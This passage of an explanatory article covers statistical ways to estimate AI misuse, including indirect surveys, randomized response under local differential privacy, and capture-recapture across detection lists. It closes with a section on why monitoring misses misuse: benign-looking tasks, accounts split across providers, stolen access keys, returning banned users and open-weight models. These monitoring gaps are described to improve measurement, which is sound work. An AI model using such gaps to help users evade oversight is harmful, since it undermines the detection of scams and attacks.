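Surveys are better suited to misuse that is common and only mildly forbidden, such as employees pasting customer files into a chatbot their employer has banned. Researchers have already tried using indirect questions to ask students whether they cheat with AI. Employees who could lose their jobs may have even more reason to want the protection that indirect questions offer.

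An AI company could estimate how much a survey misses by asking users for permission to compare their answers with their logged conversations. Suppose that, according to the logs, 200 of the users who agree broke a certain rule, and 120 of them admit it in the survey, an admission rate of 60%. If 12% of a wider group admit breaking the rule, and nobody does so falsely, the corrected rate is 0.12 / 0.60, or 20%.

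The correction assumes that people who share their logs are as honest as everyone else. They are probably more honest, which would make 20% too low. Researchers have tried only part of this idea, because Sehgal and colleagues had chat records and survey answers from different groups of people.

### Randomized response in software

Software can perform Warner's spin for the respondent. Under local differential privacy, a person's device randomizes the answer before sending it, so the collector never receives the original answer.

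The definition limits how much a single answer can reveal. For any two people with different true answers, the probability that one sends a particular reply can be at most *e*^ε times the probability that the other sends it. A smaller value of ε (epsilon), the privacy parameter, means more privacy. With Warner's *p* = 0.75, the two probabilities of sending "yes" are 0.75 and 0.25. Their ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If *p* were 0.9, the ratio would be 9, and measuring the 0.1% rate with the same standard error would take about 570,000 people instead of 3 million.

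A program will send a false "yes" when the method requires it, whereas many of the Swiss students refused to tick one. A program can also collect reports from enough people to overcome the noise. With reports from 100 million devices, the standard error for a 0.1% rate would be less than 0.01 percentage points. Google built a version of this method into its Chrome browser in 2014. One use was to see which home pages people had, because malicious software often changes them.

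This method has so far only been proposed for AI misuse. The device would have to work out the true answer, presumably with a classifier, before randomizing it. If that classifier wrongly flagged one harmless user in 1,000, the measured rate would double, however many devices took part. Repeated reports would also weaken the privacy protection. After ten independently randomized weekly reports, the ratio could reach 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The device could avoid this by storing its first randomized answer and sending it every time, but then the company could not see whether behavior had changed.

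The method adds little when a chatbot runs on a company's own computers, because the company already has the conversations. It would be more useful in an app that runs a model on the user's phone, or in a browser that people use with several chatbots, though anyone planning a serious crime could use a different browser.

### Estimating unseen cases from two lists

Capture-recapture estimates the number of cases that nobody has found. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then catch more a few days later. If the second catch includes 30% of the marked fish, it probably includes about 30% of all the fish in the lake.

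Two ways of detecting misuse can play the part of the two catches. Suppose a classifier that reads conversations finds 200 accounts running scams, and a team that studies payment and sign-up records finds 150. Sixty accounts are on both lists. The payment team therefore found 30% of the accounts on the classifier's list. If it also found 30% of all scam accounts, the total is 150 / 0.3, or 500. In general:

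total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and *m* is the number of accounts on both. Together the lists contain 290 different accounts, so about 210 are on neither list. The standard error is about 42, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 420 to 580 for the total.

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an account more likely to be on the other. Careless criminals are likely to break this assumption because they give themselves away in several ways. Imagine 1,000 scam accounts, of which 400 belong to careless people and 600 to careful ones. Each method catches half of the careless accounts and 5% of the careful ones. Each list then has 230 accounts, about 101 of them shared, and the formula gives a total of about 520. The estimate misses nearly half of the accounts, mainly those of the people who try hardest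 to hide.

Mistaken flags cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If each list in the original example also contained 100 innocent accounts, with none on both, the formula would give 300 × 250 / 60, or 1,250 instead of 500. People would have to confirm every case before comparing the lists.

With three or more lists, researchers can estimate some of the dependence between them. They still can't count people who could never appear on any list, so a capture-recapture estimate is best treated as a minimum when the lists tend to include the same people.

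Companies have not yet used this method to publish an estimate of AI misuse, but their investigations do overlap in the way it requires. Anthropic disrupted a Russian espionage campaign that broke into hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices, and Microsoft published its own report on the same method of attack in July 2026. Anthropic had records of how the attackers used Claude, whereas firms such as Mandiant start from the victims' computers. If these companies compared their lists of operations over a year, the overlap would give a rough idea of how many operations neither kind of investigation had found.

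The companies would have to compare their lists before telling each other what they had found. Anthropic shares intelligence with other companies and the authorities, which helps to stop attacks but puts the same cases on everyone's list. The extra overlap would make the estimate too low. The companies would also need to agree on what counts as one operation. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of the hacking group ShinyHunters as parts of the same operation, although they used different tools. Another investigator might reasonably count each affiliate separately.

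### Misuse that leaves no clear record

People who commit serious crimes with AI can ignore surveys and refuse to donate their chats, but an AI company sees their conversations without needing their consent. The company may still be unable to recognize the crime. One hacker in Anthropic's report had broken into and extorted two companies, and claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to them. People who seek such rewards routinely look for flaws, so a reviewer who read only the conversations about finding flaws might have seen nothing wrong.

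Other criminals use AI for routine tasks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently based in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its work more efficient and free of errors. Correcting the grammar in a message to a victim looks much like correcting it in a message to a customer. A reviewer checking a random sample of conversations would count this as harmless, so the sample measures only the share of conversations that look harmful to a reviewer.

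Sometimes even users don't know they are contributing to misuse. Antoniuk reports that a Russian operation set up a fake research center in Latin America and recruited local people, who seem to have done the research in good faith. If one of them had asked a chatbot to summarize articles for the center, the conversation would have looked like ordinary office work, and that person could have honestly denied any misuse when surveyed.

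The records are also split among companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Suppose three companies serve the same million people, and each correctly finds that 1% of them misuse its chatbot. The total number of misusers could be anywhere from 10,000, if the same people misuse all three chatbots, to 30,000, if each misuses only one. To find the total, the companies would have to match their users, which raises privacy problems and would be hard to do for people who open accounts under false names.

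A ban can move misuse instead of ending it. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that banned users may return with replacement accounts, according to EconoTimes. They may also go to a competitor, which lowers one company's misuse rate and raises another's. Some attackers don't use an account of their own. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, so their activity would have appeared under the key owner's name.

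Open-weight models are even harder to monitor, because anyone can download and run them on their own computer. No company receives those conversations, so there is nothing to sample and no list to compare. If stricter monitoring drove the most determined criminals to such models, every AI company could report a falling rate of misuse while the number of attacks stayed the same. Investigators would have to detect the change using evidence from victims, but it is often hard to tell whether a scam message or a piece of malware came from an AI model.
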